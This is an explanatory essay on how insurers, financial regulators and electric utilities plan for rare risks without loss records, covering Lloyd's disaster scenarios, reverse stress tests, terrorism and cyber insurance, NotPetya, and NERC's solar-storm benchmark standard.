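Next, someone has to filter the posts, merging duplicates and dropping dangers the company already manages. Swiss Re publishes a selection every year. Its *New emerging risk insights* (2025) features eight risks, chosen because they are new, are changing fast or seem urgent.

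The third step is to describe how a loss would arise. In this example, a fraudster uses a cloned voice to tell a customer's clerk to make a payment, the clerk obeys, and the customer claims on its crime insurance. If a thousand customers approve payments in the same way, the same fraud could work on many of them.

The company then rates the risk. The CRO Forum, a group of chief risk officers from large insurers, has published a "risk radar" every year since 2005. It rates each risk's impact as small, medium or high, and groups risks by whether significant effects have already appeared in claims, are expected to first appear in one to five years, or are expected to first appear in five to ten years, according to SCOR's *2019 Risk Radar, a CRO Forum Publication*. The ratings are a working group's opinions and do not include a probability.

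Finally, the company gives the risk an owner, perhaps the head of crime insurance, who decides what to do. The owner could ask applicants whether their staff phone back on a known number before paying, limit the payout for this kind of fraud, or review the matter in six months. Outsiders can read the published lists but seldom see these decisions, so they can't easily tell how well the process works.

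### Planning for a loss without knowing its probability

Some tools, such as scenario analysis, can be used without estimating likelihood. Lloyd's of London mainly asks its syndicates, the separately capitalised businesses that sell insurance there, how much they would lose in a given scenario. Banks, however, guessed how often each scenario would happen so that they could enter it in their capital models.

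In *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, Lloyd's sets out eleven events for which every syndicate must estimate its losses. Nine are natural disasters, such as a Florida windstorm and a Japanese earthquake, and the others are terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate must also devise two events of its own that could cause it large losses and that the other scenarios don't cover. Syndicates must report on more specialised scenarios, such as an aircraft collision, only if the loss would exceed a threshold.

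These estimates can force a syndicate to change its business. If a syndicate has its own capital model, Lloyd's limits its loss from any one scenario, before reinsurance, to 80 per cent of its capital and expected profit combined, and its loss after reinsurance to 30 per cent. The limits apply without any agreement on how likely the scenario is. Suppose a syndicate's capital and expected profit total £200m, which makes its limit after reinsurance £60m. If it would lose £90m from a Florida windstorm after reinsurance, it has to buy more reinsurance or insure less property in Florida.

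But for these syndicates, the limits do not apply to the two events they invent themselves. A syndicate could use one to describe a hazard that Lloyd's had overlooked without triggering the limits, however large the loss. Lloyd's does apply the limits to events invented by syndicates that use its standard model.

Reverse stress testing starts with the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it. The Bank of England, which supervises UK insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, expects them to include reverse stress testing in their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which an insurer examines its particular risks and how much capital it needs to cover them.

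Suppose an insurer has $400m of capital and must hold at least $250m. A loss of $150m would bring it to the minimum. It has sold 2,000 cyber policies that each pay up to $1m, so 150 full claims would cause that loss. Ordinary thefts would not hit that many customers at once, so staff look for something the customers share, and find that 600 use the same cloud provider. If a long outage led a quarter of those 600 to claim in full, the insurer's capital would fall to the minimum. The insurer can now limit how many of the provider's customers it covers, or how much it pays for a cloud outage, even though no such outage has ever happened and nobody knows its probability.

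The method still depends on someone thinking of the shared provider, but it narrows the search because it is easier to work out what could hit 150 customers at once than what could go wrong in general.

### How long can a service be down?

Operational resilience rules start from the interruption of a service. UK banks and insurers must identify the services whose failure would do serious harm and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption they could accept, usually measured as a length of time. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

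If the regional bank with the forged invoices were British, it might decide that customers could wait no more than two days for their wages. The head of payments would then have to work out what the bank could do if an outage lasted into a third day. It might send payments through another network, or lend customers the missing money. Either plan would help, whatever caused the outage. Under these rules, the low likelihood score that someone guessed for the outage matters less.

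It still matters somewhat, because the bank has to judge which scenarios are plausible. It could test itself against a three-day outage and dismiss a two-week outage as far-fetched. If every bank were cut off at once, one bank's alternative network might not connect it to anyone.

Regulators therefore run industry-wide exercises. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* covers disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and its findings are due in summer 2027. In November 2026 the Bank confirmed that it would include frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, in its 2027 test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two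 years.

### Three bad weeks in May

In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority tested 25 insurers by sending them news of one invented disaster after another over three weeks. The disasters included a market crash, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes and hurricanes. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates, likened the test to a fire drill.

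No insurer in the stress test fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). But most would have exceeded their own risk appetite if they had taken no action. Many planned to ask their parent companies for help, but the test did not check whether those parents could afford it in the same crisis.

The insurers' estimates for the ransomware attack varied considerably. Insurers had less history and weaker models for ransomware than for hurricanes, so they relied on judgement, and several lacked detailed information about their customers' technology and suppliers. An insurer without that information could not complete the reverse stress test above, because it would not know that 600 customers shared a provider.

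The exercise exposed weaknesses that a loss record would have missed, but the authority does not plan another before 2029. Three years is a long gap between exercises, given that AI-assisted attacks rose sharply within one autumn. Seers and Tinson (2026) reported in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* that insurers had asked the authority to rethink the format, partly because of the heavy reporting demands.

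### What experts leave out

These tools rely on judgement instead of records, and psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate causes left off a list. In a 1978 paper, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. The last branch was "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 47 per cent of failures to that branch and three others, including the ignition. A second group saw the diagram without those three branches. They should have attributed the whole 47 per cent to "all other problems", but attributed only 14 per cent to it. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

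A risk committee looking at a tidy list may be slow to notice what is missing, so asking it whether the list is complete is a poor check. It would be better to have a second group draw up its own list before seeing the first.

Another problem is that detail can make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year. They asked another group about a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The typical estimates were 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake version, although the first event includes the second. Lloyd's avoids part of this problem by asking for an estimate of the loss from a scenario rather than its probability.

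Some hazards drop out because nobody can score them. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members about AI because it had no claims data. It wrote 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, but only four scenarios got at least six answers, the minimum for analysis. The other 61 have no published score because respondents knew little about how their customers used AI and found the questions difficult.

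The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) also marks six scenarios on its full list as removed. Two of these concerned AI losses adding up across many policies, one for liability insurance and one for property. Another was a power cut caused by an AI malfunction. The list gives no reasons for the removals, though there may have been good ones, such as overlap with other entries. But these three scenarios concerned accumulation, many losses arising at once from one cause, which is what an insurer most needs to understand about a shared technology.

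Averaging the scores also hid disagreement. A quarter of those who considered a computer outage caused by AI thought the loss could reach the policy's full limit, while more than a third put it at about 15 per cent of the limit. The average was 2.87 out of 5, labelled "minor". Likelihood scores depended largely on whether customers already used AI in the way described, so recalls of AI-designed products scored 1.45, even though respondents expected such use to grow. The association presents the scores as opinions and suggests following up with detailed case studies, which would suit these hazards better than scores.

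### Pandemics and generative AI on the published lists

Swiss Re's 2017 SONAR report listed underestimated infectious diseases among its more distant risks, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Covid-19 arrived less than three years later. The CRO Forum's *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2019) also included pandemics, but described them only as a risk to life insurance.

Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic, because since 2016 the EU's standard capital formula has made them allow for a year in which death rates rise by 0.15 percentage points. An insurer covering a million people for €100,000 each has to be able to absorb 1,500 extra deaths, which would cost it €150m. But pandemics had a loss history, and regulators could look back to the influenza of 1918.

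Other insurers expected less trouble. Many of their losses came from governments closing businesses, and customers claimed for cancelled events and lost trade. Many US property insurers had protected themselves with a standard virus exclusion, written in 2006 after the SARS outbreak. In Britain, some insurers had sold small businesses cover for disease without expecting a national lockdown, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that they had to pay on many of those policies. Insurers had listed the hazard but missed an important way it could cause losses.

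Customers could also have insured themselves against a pandemic. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships had bought pandemic cover for years, and collected more than £100m when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. Yet when the broker Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re began offering businesses epidemic insurance in 2018, hardly anyone bought it.

Generative AI comes closer to being a hazard with no loss record. In its 2019 entry on AI, the CRO Forum warned that machines might make decisions for people, with unpredictable results and complicated questions of liability. Its *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2022), published before ChatGPT's release that November, repeated the entry almost word for word, adding only a little on regulation. The entry did not mention systems that write text or code. A separate entry on misinformation did better, warning that faked video, audio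 and text were becoming quick and easy to make and that criminals could use them for fraud.

Listing a risk before it occurs deserves only modest credit. The 2019 radar had more than thirty entries, including war, extreme weather, cyber attacks and political unrest, so most large disasters of the following decade would match one of them. It also included no probabilities, which makes it hard to say that it was wrong.

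A better test is whether anybody acted. The Lloyd's Market Association found in 2025 that insurers still collected little data on customers' use of AI when selling policies. By then AI had been on the CRO Forum's radar for at least six years, and adding a question to an application form is easy. Concern about AI rose much faster than this kind of preparation. In Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026), AI moved from tenth to second place among companies' main worries between 2025 and 2026, well after the technology had become familiar.

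### When a list changes what a firm does

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reject the criticism that the tools look backward. A syndicate may have to cut its exposure to a storm that has never happened, and a bank may have to build a second way to pay wages without knowing what will disable the first. These examples are further evidence against the strong claim that risk frameworks cannot work without loss data.

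Critics who say that the tools mostly produce lists also have good evidence. Under the EU's Solvency II directive, an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment is not used to calculate its capital requirement. If the insurer writes that a cloud outage would ruin it, its required capital does not automatically rise. The assessment may still persuade the insurer's board or supervisor to act, but neither has to.

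Since Covid-19, Lloyd's has published a scenario in which a new pandemic costs the world economy $13.6tn over five years, with a range from $7.3tn to $41.7tn depending on severity, according to Insurance Business' *Lloyd's pandemic scenario projects $13.6 trillion in global economic losses*. A pandemic is still not among the eleven events for which every syndicate must report its losses, so the published scenario, unlike the Florida windstorm, does not by itself limit what a syndicate can sell. Leaving pandemics out may be sensible, since many insurers have excluded infectious disease from their policies since 2020 and might have little left to report.

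The tools seem to work best when someone outside the firm chooses the event, asks for a figure and sets a limit on that figure. This is easier for a hurricane than for a hazard nobody has yet described, and the outsider can miss risks too. The Bank of England's AI scenario will meet the first condition, because the Bank will choose the event. A bank that does badly could still file the result and change nothing, unless its supervisors insist.

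## Insuring terrorism after 2001 and cyber attacks in the early years

A supervisor can ask an insurer what a cloud outage would cost without the two agreeing on how likely one is. But an insurer that sells cover for the outage needs at least a rough estimate of its probability to set a price. Insurers faced this problem with both terrorism and cyber attacks. The losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 were far larger than any in their records, and they started selling cyber policies when they had hardly any records of cyber losses.

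### Free cover, then almost none

Before September 2001, US insurers normally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Much of this was silent cover, meaning that the policy neither named nor excluded terrorism and so might pay for it. Insurers had already paid roughly $500m for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and about $125m for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but neither loss was large enough to make them charge separately for terrorism.

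The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, paid about two-thirds of that. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned the reinsurer General Re, told shareholders that the whole industry had focused on its past losses when it should have considered how much it could lose. In pricing property cover, General Re had charged for the risk of storms, fires, explosions and earthquakes, but not for terrorism.

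Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism first, mostly when their contracts came up for renewal in January 2002. Insurers would then have had to bear the losses from any new attack alone, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude terrorism. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had agreed. Insurers could not exclude it from workers' compensation, because state law requires those policies to cover injuries at work whatever the cause.

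Lenders often insist on insurance, so developers without terrorism cover had trouble borrowing. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, counted more than $15bn of delayed or cancelled projects, and the White House said 300,000 construction jobs had been lost. Both were campaigning for a federal programme, and the economy was weak for other reasons, so the figures may exaggerate the effect of the lack of insurance.

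### How the US programme divides a loss

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, though customers may decline it. In return, the Treasury repays insurers for part of a large loss.

Suppose an insurer collected $1bn in premiums for these kinds of insurance last year, and an attack now costs it $1bn in claims.

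| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible (20% of last year's premiums) | $200m | $0 |
| Remaining $800m | $160m | $640m |
| Total | $360m | $640m |

The treasury secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, which requires losses of at least $5m. Terrorism losses across the industry must also pass the programme's trigger of $200m in the year. The trigger can hurt a small insurer. An insurer with $100m in premiums and $150m in losses would have a deductible of $20m, and the government would owe it $104m if the trigger were met. It would get nothing if all other insurers together lost less than $50m.

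The government charges no premium in advance but recovers its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover. If insurers' own payments total less than an industry-wide amount ($58.7bn for 2026), the Treasury must collect 140 per cent of what it spent to make up the difference. If the insurer in the example were the only one with losses, the Treasury would pay out $640m and collect $896m.

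That $58.7bn is almost the same as the insured cost of the 2001 attacks. If all the insured losses from an attack of that size were in the types of insurance the programme covers, policyholders would eventually repay more than the government had spent, so the government would mainly be lending insurers money when they needed it most. The government takes on more lasting risk for losses between $58.7bn and $100bn. Above $100bn, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so the remaining cost falls on the victims.

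Sartain (2025) told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that limiting each insurer's potential loss lets it quantify its exposure and offer cover. The insurer in the example does not need to know how likely an attack is to decide whether it could survive a $360m loss. However, the programme's only cap on losses is the $100bn limit for the whole industry, so claims of $5bn would still cost this insurer $1.16bn.

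Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up capacity. It has extended the programme four times, and the current law expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway (2026), in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). In September the Senate passed its own bill to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House bill, as it left committee, would raise the $5m certification threshold to $10m from 2029, while the Senate bill, as introduced, would change only the expiry date. House leaders then scheduled the Senate bill for 8 December (Newsroom America (2026), in *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*).

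The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the programme has never paid a claim.

### Britain's fund, paid for in advance

Britain had faced the same problem nine years earlier. In April 1992, an IRA bomb at the Baltic Exchange in the City of London caused an estimated £800m of damage. Reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism in Britain, and in 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers.

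Member insurers pass Pool Re the premiums that customers pay for terrorism cover. After an attack, each insurer bears the first part of its loss and Pool Re pays the rest from its fund. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re money, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee. Pool Re has paid more than £600m in claims, including for the Bishopsgate bomb of 1993 and the Manchester bomb of 1996, and has never needed the Treasury's money.

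In Britain, buyers of terrorism cover pay before an attack, whereas the US programme can charge every commercial policyholder afterwards. The British approach requires a price to be set in advance, and Pool Re had no better way than anyone else to estimate the chance of an attack. But it could start with a rough price and build up a fund, because the Treasury would lend it money if a large attack came early.

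Pool Re's cover also had gaps. By 2017 insurers had long covered terrorism, but they had thought of it mainly as damage to buildings. After the London Bridge attack that year, police closed Borough Market for more than a week, and traders whose property was undamaged could not claim for the business they lost. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re cover such losses.

### Pricing an attack

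In 2002 three modelling firms released terrorism models that used the same method as their hurricane models. For a given target and weapon, engineers can estimate how badly a blast would damage each building nearby, so the model can calculate the cost of an attack that has never happened.

The frequency of attacks was much harder to estimate, because physics does not limit how often people plan them. Applied Insurance Research asked former intelligence and law enforcement officials how likely various attacks were. Risk Management Solutions used game theory and assumed that attackers weigh a target's value against its defences. In its model, guarding one building makes an attack on another more likely. A frequency based on past attacks would not reflect this shift.

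The Insurance Services Office, which suggests rates to US insurers, used the first of these models to propose terrorism rates by city. After regulators and city officials objected, the office cut the rates for the cities at greatest risk by more than half. No loss record existed to show whether the original or the reduced rates were more accurate.

Insurers can avoid estimating how often attacks will happen by using only the damage part of a model. They simulate a truck bomb on each block of a city and add up the claims they would have to pay. An insurer that could lose $1bn on one block can then decline to cover another building there. This method limits how much exposure the insurer accumulates in one place, but it doesn't produce a price for the cover.

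Insurers sold plenty of terrorism cover anyway. The share of policies that included it rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to about 60 per cent by 2006. The Federal Insurance Office found that the share was 76 per cent in 2025, but those policies accounted for only 41 per cent of the value of insured property, down from 51 per cent a year earlier. Where insurers charge separately, terrorism makes up between 2 and 3 per cent of the premium. For about 31 per cent of cover, they charge nothing extra, as they did before 2001. The broker Aon told the office that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80 per cent since the programme began.

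From 2003 to 2025, insurers collected about $64bn in premiums for terrorism cover, excluding insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks. That is close to the cost of one attack like those of 2001, so average premiums would roughly cover losses, before expenses, if such an attack happened once every 20 to 25 years. Just over 20 years without one cannot show whether the frequency is once in 15 years or once in 200.

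Private reinsurers have partly returned to the terrorism market. In Britain, Pool Re began buying cover from them in 2015. In the United States, they offer much more terrorism cover than they did just after the 2001 attacks, but the Reinsurance Association of America told the Federal Insurance Office that this supply depends on the federal programme continuing. Reinsurance for natural disasters has grown faster than reinsurance for terrorism.

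Most US insurers still exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks at least in part, and reinsurers cover little of this risk. The law allows this if the insurer also excludes such losses when terrorists are not involved. Since the Treasury reimburses only a share of what insurers pay out, these exclusions also reduce the federal cover.

### Cyber cover by questionnaire

AIG began selling one of the first cyber policies in 1997. The policy mainly covered a company's liability to other people if hackers broke into its systems. Insurers had few claims to learn from, and companies often kept attacks secret. In 2003 a California law began requiring companies to tell people when hackers might have taken their data, and other states copied it. Companies could now insure the cost of notifying people, and insurers had a public record of breaches.

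Insurers began with low limits, so a bad guess about one customer could not ruin them. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues examined how insurers set prices, using more than 200 sets of documents the insurers had filed with state regulators. Some charged small companies a flat rate. Most started with a base price that depended on the customer's revenue or assets, and multiplied it by factors for things like industry, past claims and security.

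For example, a clinic's base price might be $5,000. The insurer multiplies it by 1.2 because medical records are sensitive, then by 0.85 because the clinic's answers to a questionnaire suggest good security. The premium is $5,100.

The calculation looks precise, but the insurer still needs a basis for the $5,000. In some filings, insurers acknowledged that they had looked at competitors' prices. Others adapted figures from different kinds of liability insurance or relied on underwriters' judgement. A newcomer could reasonably copy a competitor that had more claims experience. But the Lloyd's underwriters Knight described could survive on guesswork because their mistakes on unrelated ventures tended to cancel out. If twenty insurers copy one competitor's price, they all repeat any mistake in it, and those mistakes don't cancel out.

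The questionnaires covered topics such as passwords, encryption and how many personal records a company held. Romanosky and colleagues found little in them about how customers' systems depended on others. An insurer could therefore learn a lot about each clinic it insured without learning that hundreds of them used the same billing software.

### NotPetya and the cover nobody had priced

In June 2017, hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread malicious software known as NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims could not get them back by paying. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10bn of damage, by a White House estimate. The US and UK governments blamed the Russian military.

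The US drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers and claimed about $1.4bn, mostly on property policies rather than cyber ones. These "all risks" policies covered damage to data and software and did not exclude cyber attacks. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges read the exclusion as referring to military action in the ordinary sense. The trial judge also noted that insurers had known that governments were launching cyber attacks but had not changed the wording. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

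Property Claim Services, a firm that tracks insurers' losses, estimated that NotPetya cost insurers more than $3bn, about 90 per cent of it through silent cover. Claims on cyber policies alone would therefore have left out most of the loss. Property insurers had repeated the mistake they made with terrorism before 2001 by covering a new danger because they had never decided to exclude it.

In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its syndicates to state clearly in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, beginning with property policies in January 2020. A clear exclusion protects the insurer, and customers can see from it that they may need to buy a separate policy.

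In August 2022, Lloyd's went further and required cyber policies sold there from the end of March 2023 to exclude losses from war, and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. The policies also had to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. They could still cover a state-backed theft of one company's data.

This would not necessarily settle another case like Merck's. The US and UK governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and a company with no working computers can't easily wait that long. The attack badly disrupted Ukraine, but Merck is based in the United States, and only some of the clauses that Lloyd's insurers can use preserve cover for computers outside the country that the attack impairs.

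The US terrorism programme might not help either. It covers cyber attacks only if they are part of an effort to coerce the American public or influence the US government. An attack aimed at Ukraine would be hard to fit into that definition, even if most of the damage occurred in New Jersey. The American Academy of Actuaries warned the Federal Insurance Office that companies might not know whether the programme applied if the attackers' identity was uncertain.

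### Ransomware and a faster record

Ransomware attacks surged from 2019. In 2020, claims and related legal costs on standalone US cyber policies rose to about 73 per cent of premiums, from an average of 42 per cent in the previous five years, according to the rating agency Fitch. Insurers raised prices, and by late 2021 US cyber cover cost more than twice as much as it had a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh's index.

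Insurers also lowered limits and made customers share more of the cost of ransomware. Many refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. According to the Federal Insurance Office, the market had largely adapted to the more frequent attacks by 2022, and the ratio of claims to premiums then fell. Better security was probably only part of the reason, since higher premiums lower that ratio even if claims stay the same.

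Cyber insurers could correct their prices within about three years because they had many claims and renewed most policies annually. In 2025, US insurers paid $139m in ransoms on 2,198 claims, an average of about $63,000. Most such attacks hit one company at a time, so they come fairly close to meeting the conditions that let insurers pool the risk of house fires. The market does not depend on a long loss history, which may be a less useful guide after the rise in attacks in late 2026.

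Cyber insurance has also stayed small. US cyber policies reported to the Treasury for 2025 could pay out at most $1.9tn, compared with $159tn for commercial property policies.

### What neither market would insure

| | Terrorism | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of early prices | Blast models and expert judgement | Questionnaires, judgement and competitors' prices |
| New evidence since | No certified US attack | Thousands of claims a year |
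| US federal support | 80% of losses above the deductible | Only for certified terrorism |
| Main gaps | Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks | War, state-backed attacks that disable a country, failures of shared infrastructure |

Insurers covered both terrorism and cyber attacks without a reliable loss history, so the strong claim that risk frameworks need one fails here too. They did this by limiting how much they could lose. Low policy limits kept potential losses on early cyber coverage affordable, and exclusions later removed some of the worst events. Federal support served much the same purpose for terrorism. In both markets, the largest gaps in coverage are for events that could hit many customers at once.

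In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, put the insured cost at up to $1.5bn. The Federal Insurance Office describes it as a "near miss", since a similar failure could have been far worse. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, and many policies pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted several hours. A longer outage could have led thousands of customers to claim in the same week, and insurers cannot estimate how likely that is from separate ransomware claims, however many they have.

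### The case against government support

Private reinsurers can hardly compete with a government that charges nothing in advance. The programme was supposed to give the industry time to develop a long-term private solution, but the Congressional Research Service finds little apparent success in doing so. Each time the programme has come up for renewal, some critics have argued that Congress should let it expire.

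Investors did not react as if the programme was badly needed. Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei (2004) studied share prices around thirteen events leading up to the 2002 law. If a shortage of insurance was holding back construction and property companies, their shares should have risen as the law became more likely. Instead, the effect on share prices was mostly negative in the industries the law was most likely to affect.

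The researchers thought the law might have blocked better private arrangements. They also suggested that investors might have expected that, without the law, the government would pay more generously after an attack. In that case, the fall in share prices would be weak evidence of crowding out.

Congress later reduced the government's role. Between 2015 and 2020, it raised the trigger from $100m to $200m and cut the government's share of losses above the deductible from 85 to 80 per cent. The Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption from these changes. Insurers could evidently carry more of the risk than before, though this doesn't show that they could carry all of it.

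There is less evidence on what would happen without the programme. It lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, too short a time to learn much. Some insurers had already sold policies whose terrorism cover would end if the law expired, according to the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, a group of insurance buyers. Insurers sell a few thousand policies without federal support, for about $212m in premiums in 2025, so some private cover would remain. Most of the organisations that told the Federal Insurance Office they needed the programme benefit from it.

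Critics also worry that cheap terrorism cover gives building owners less reason to pay for guards and barriers, and the US surcharge after an attack would not depend on how well each customer had protected its property. Pool Re has tried to deal with this by offering discounts for security measures. There is little direct evidence that insured owners take less care.

Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani (2005) argued that subsidised terrorism insurance could be useful because it gives owners less reason to spend on protecting their buildings. Barriers around one building may send attackers to the one next door, so without a subsidy each owner has a reason to spend more on protection than is good for everyone together.

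Their argument is less convincing for cyber attacks. A company that fixes its software may send some thieves elsewhere, but it also stops malicious software from spreading through its systems to customers and suppliers. Cheap government cover could also have weakened the pressure that led companies to improve their login security after 2020.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that two agencies assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks warranted a federal insurance response. A programme that paid only for extremely large losses, and charged for the cover in advance as Pool Re does, would leave ordinary ransomware claims with private insurers, who would still have a reason to check their customers' security. The government would have to price the risk of extremely large losses with no better loss history than the insurers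 have.

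## How electric utilities plan for rare and severe grid threats

An insurer can exclude a hazard it can't price, but an electric utility remains exposed to storms and attacks even if no one has estimated the risk. Utilities in North America follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit regulator. In the United States, these standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Some cover hazards that have caused very few or no blackouts.

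### Planning for ordinary failures

Planners start with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two lines bring power into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). If each is carrying 600 MW and one fails, the other must carry 1,200 MW and overloads. The operator can therefore send at most 1,000 MW over the pair, although together they could carry 2,000 MW.

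N-1 requires no estimate of how likely a failure is. It protects the city against a fallen tree, a faulty switch or something nobody has thought of, as long as only one line fails. NERC's planning standard also covers some multiple failures, such as the loss of two circuits on one tower. Planners must study the effects of worse combinations but are not required to prevent those effects.

This makes sense if failures are independent. If each of two lines is out for one hour in 1,000, both will be out for one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. The calculation does not hold if one ice storm can bring down both lines.

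Another rule relies directly on breakdown records. Many planners aim to have enough power stations that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years, on average. They use each station's past breakdown rate to calculate how often too many stations would be out at once.

Suppose twelve stations of 100 MW each serve a demand of 800 MW, so a shortage occurs when five or more are out. If each station is out 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is a shortage on about one day in 15 years, which meets the target. Now suppose that frozen equipment raises the outage rate to 20 per cent on the five coldest days of each year. The yearly average rises only to 5.2 per cent, and a planner who uses it still expects a shortage on one day in 12 years. The correct figure is more than four days in ten years. The records include the cold-weather breakdowns, but the average does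 not show that they happen on the same few days.

### The threats that NERC named in 2010

In June 2010 NERC and the US Department of Energy published a report on "high-impact, low-frequency" risks to the grid. According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC and DOE Release Bulk Power System Risk Report* (2010), the report came out of a two-day workshop on three threats: a coordinated cyber or physical attack, a pandemic, and geomagnetic disturbances (solar storms) together with electromagnetic pulses, which a high-altitude nuclear explosion can cause. These events had happened rarely or never, so planners had no failure rates for their usual calculations.

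These threats also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. An attacker can choose several important sites and hit them at the same time, which could take the grid "outside the protection provided by traditional planning and operating criteria", according to the report (quoted in Messmer, 2010, *Cyberattacks*). The attacker can also adapt as operators respond. A pandemic could keep control-room staff at many utilities away from work in the same week, and a solar storm can affect transformers across a continent within minutes. A follow-up document, excerpted by OurEnergyPolicy, contrasts these events with hurricanes and ice storms, for which the industry already had well-established procedures.

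When planners can't calculate how often an event will happen, they can still define a severe version of it, called a benchmark event, and require the grid to withstand it. NERC's most fully developed example is a solar storm.

### A solar storm as a number

In March 1989 a solar storm disturbed the Earth's magnetic field and blacked out Quebec. The changing field drove currents through the ground and through Hydro-Québec's long transmission lines. Such currents make transformers overheat and absorb large amounts of reactive power, which grid operators use to control voltage. Equipment supporting the voltage shut off automatically, and the system collapsed in about 90 seconds. About 6 million people lost power, many of them for around nine hours.

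FERC ordered standards on solar storms in May 2013 and approved one on operating procedures a year later. In September 2016 it approved TPL-007, which contains the benchmark event. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) defines the storm by the electric field it produces along the ground. The reference value is 8 volts per kilometre, which NERC expects about once in 100 years. Each utility adjusts it for its location:

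Peak field = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

Here α adjusts for distance from the magnetic pole. It is 1 at a geomagnetic latitude of 60 degrees or more and falls to 0.1 at 40 degrees or less. β adjusts for the type of rock underground, because the field is stronger where the rock conducts electricity poorly. It is 1 for the rock under Quebec and ranges from 0.21 to 1.17 elsewhere. In one of NERC's examples, a utility at 55 degrees has an α of 0.56 and a β of 1.17, so it must plan for 5.2 volts per kilometre. A utility in Florida would plan for about 0.6.

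The adjustment can decide whether a utility has to study a transformer for overheating, which the standard requires if the transformer would carry at least 75 amperes per phase. A field of 5.2 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,040 volts. If the circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, about 208 amperes will flow, or 69 in each of the line's three phases, so no study is required. At the full 8 volts per kilometre, the transformer would carry 107 amperes per phase and would need one.

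NERC's *TPL-007-4* requires a utility to repeat the whole assessment at least every 60 months, for times of both high and low demand. The grid fails the test if its voltage collapses or if failures spread out of control. The utility may cut off some customers to prevent this. A utility that fails must draw up a plan to fix the problem, with deadlines of two years for changes such as new operating procedures and four years for new hardware.

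### Where the 8 volts came from

NERC's drafting team used measurements of the hazard because too few geomagnetic storms had caused losses for it to work from loss data. Instruments in northern Europe had recorded the magnetic field every ten seconds from 1993 to 2013, and the team calculated the electric field that each disturbance would have produced in Quebec's rock.

The 21-year record begins four years after the Quebec blackout. A 1-in-100-year storm has only about a 19 per cent chance of occurring in a period that long, so the team had to extrapolate. Solar activity also rises and falls over about 11 years, which violates the usual assumption that every year is alike. The team added a term for this cycle, although the record covers fewer than two cycles.

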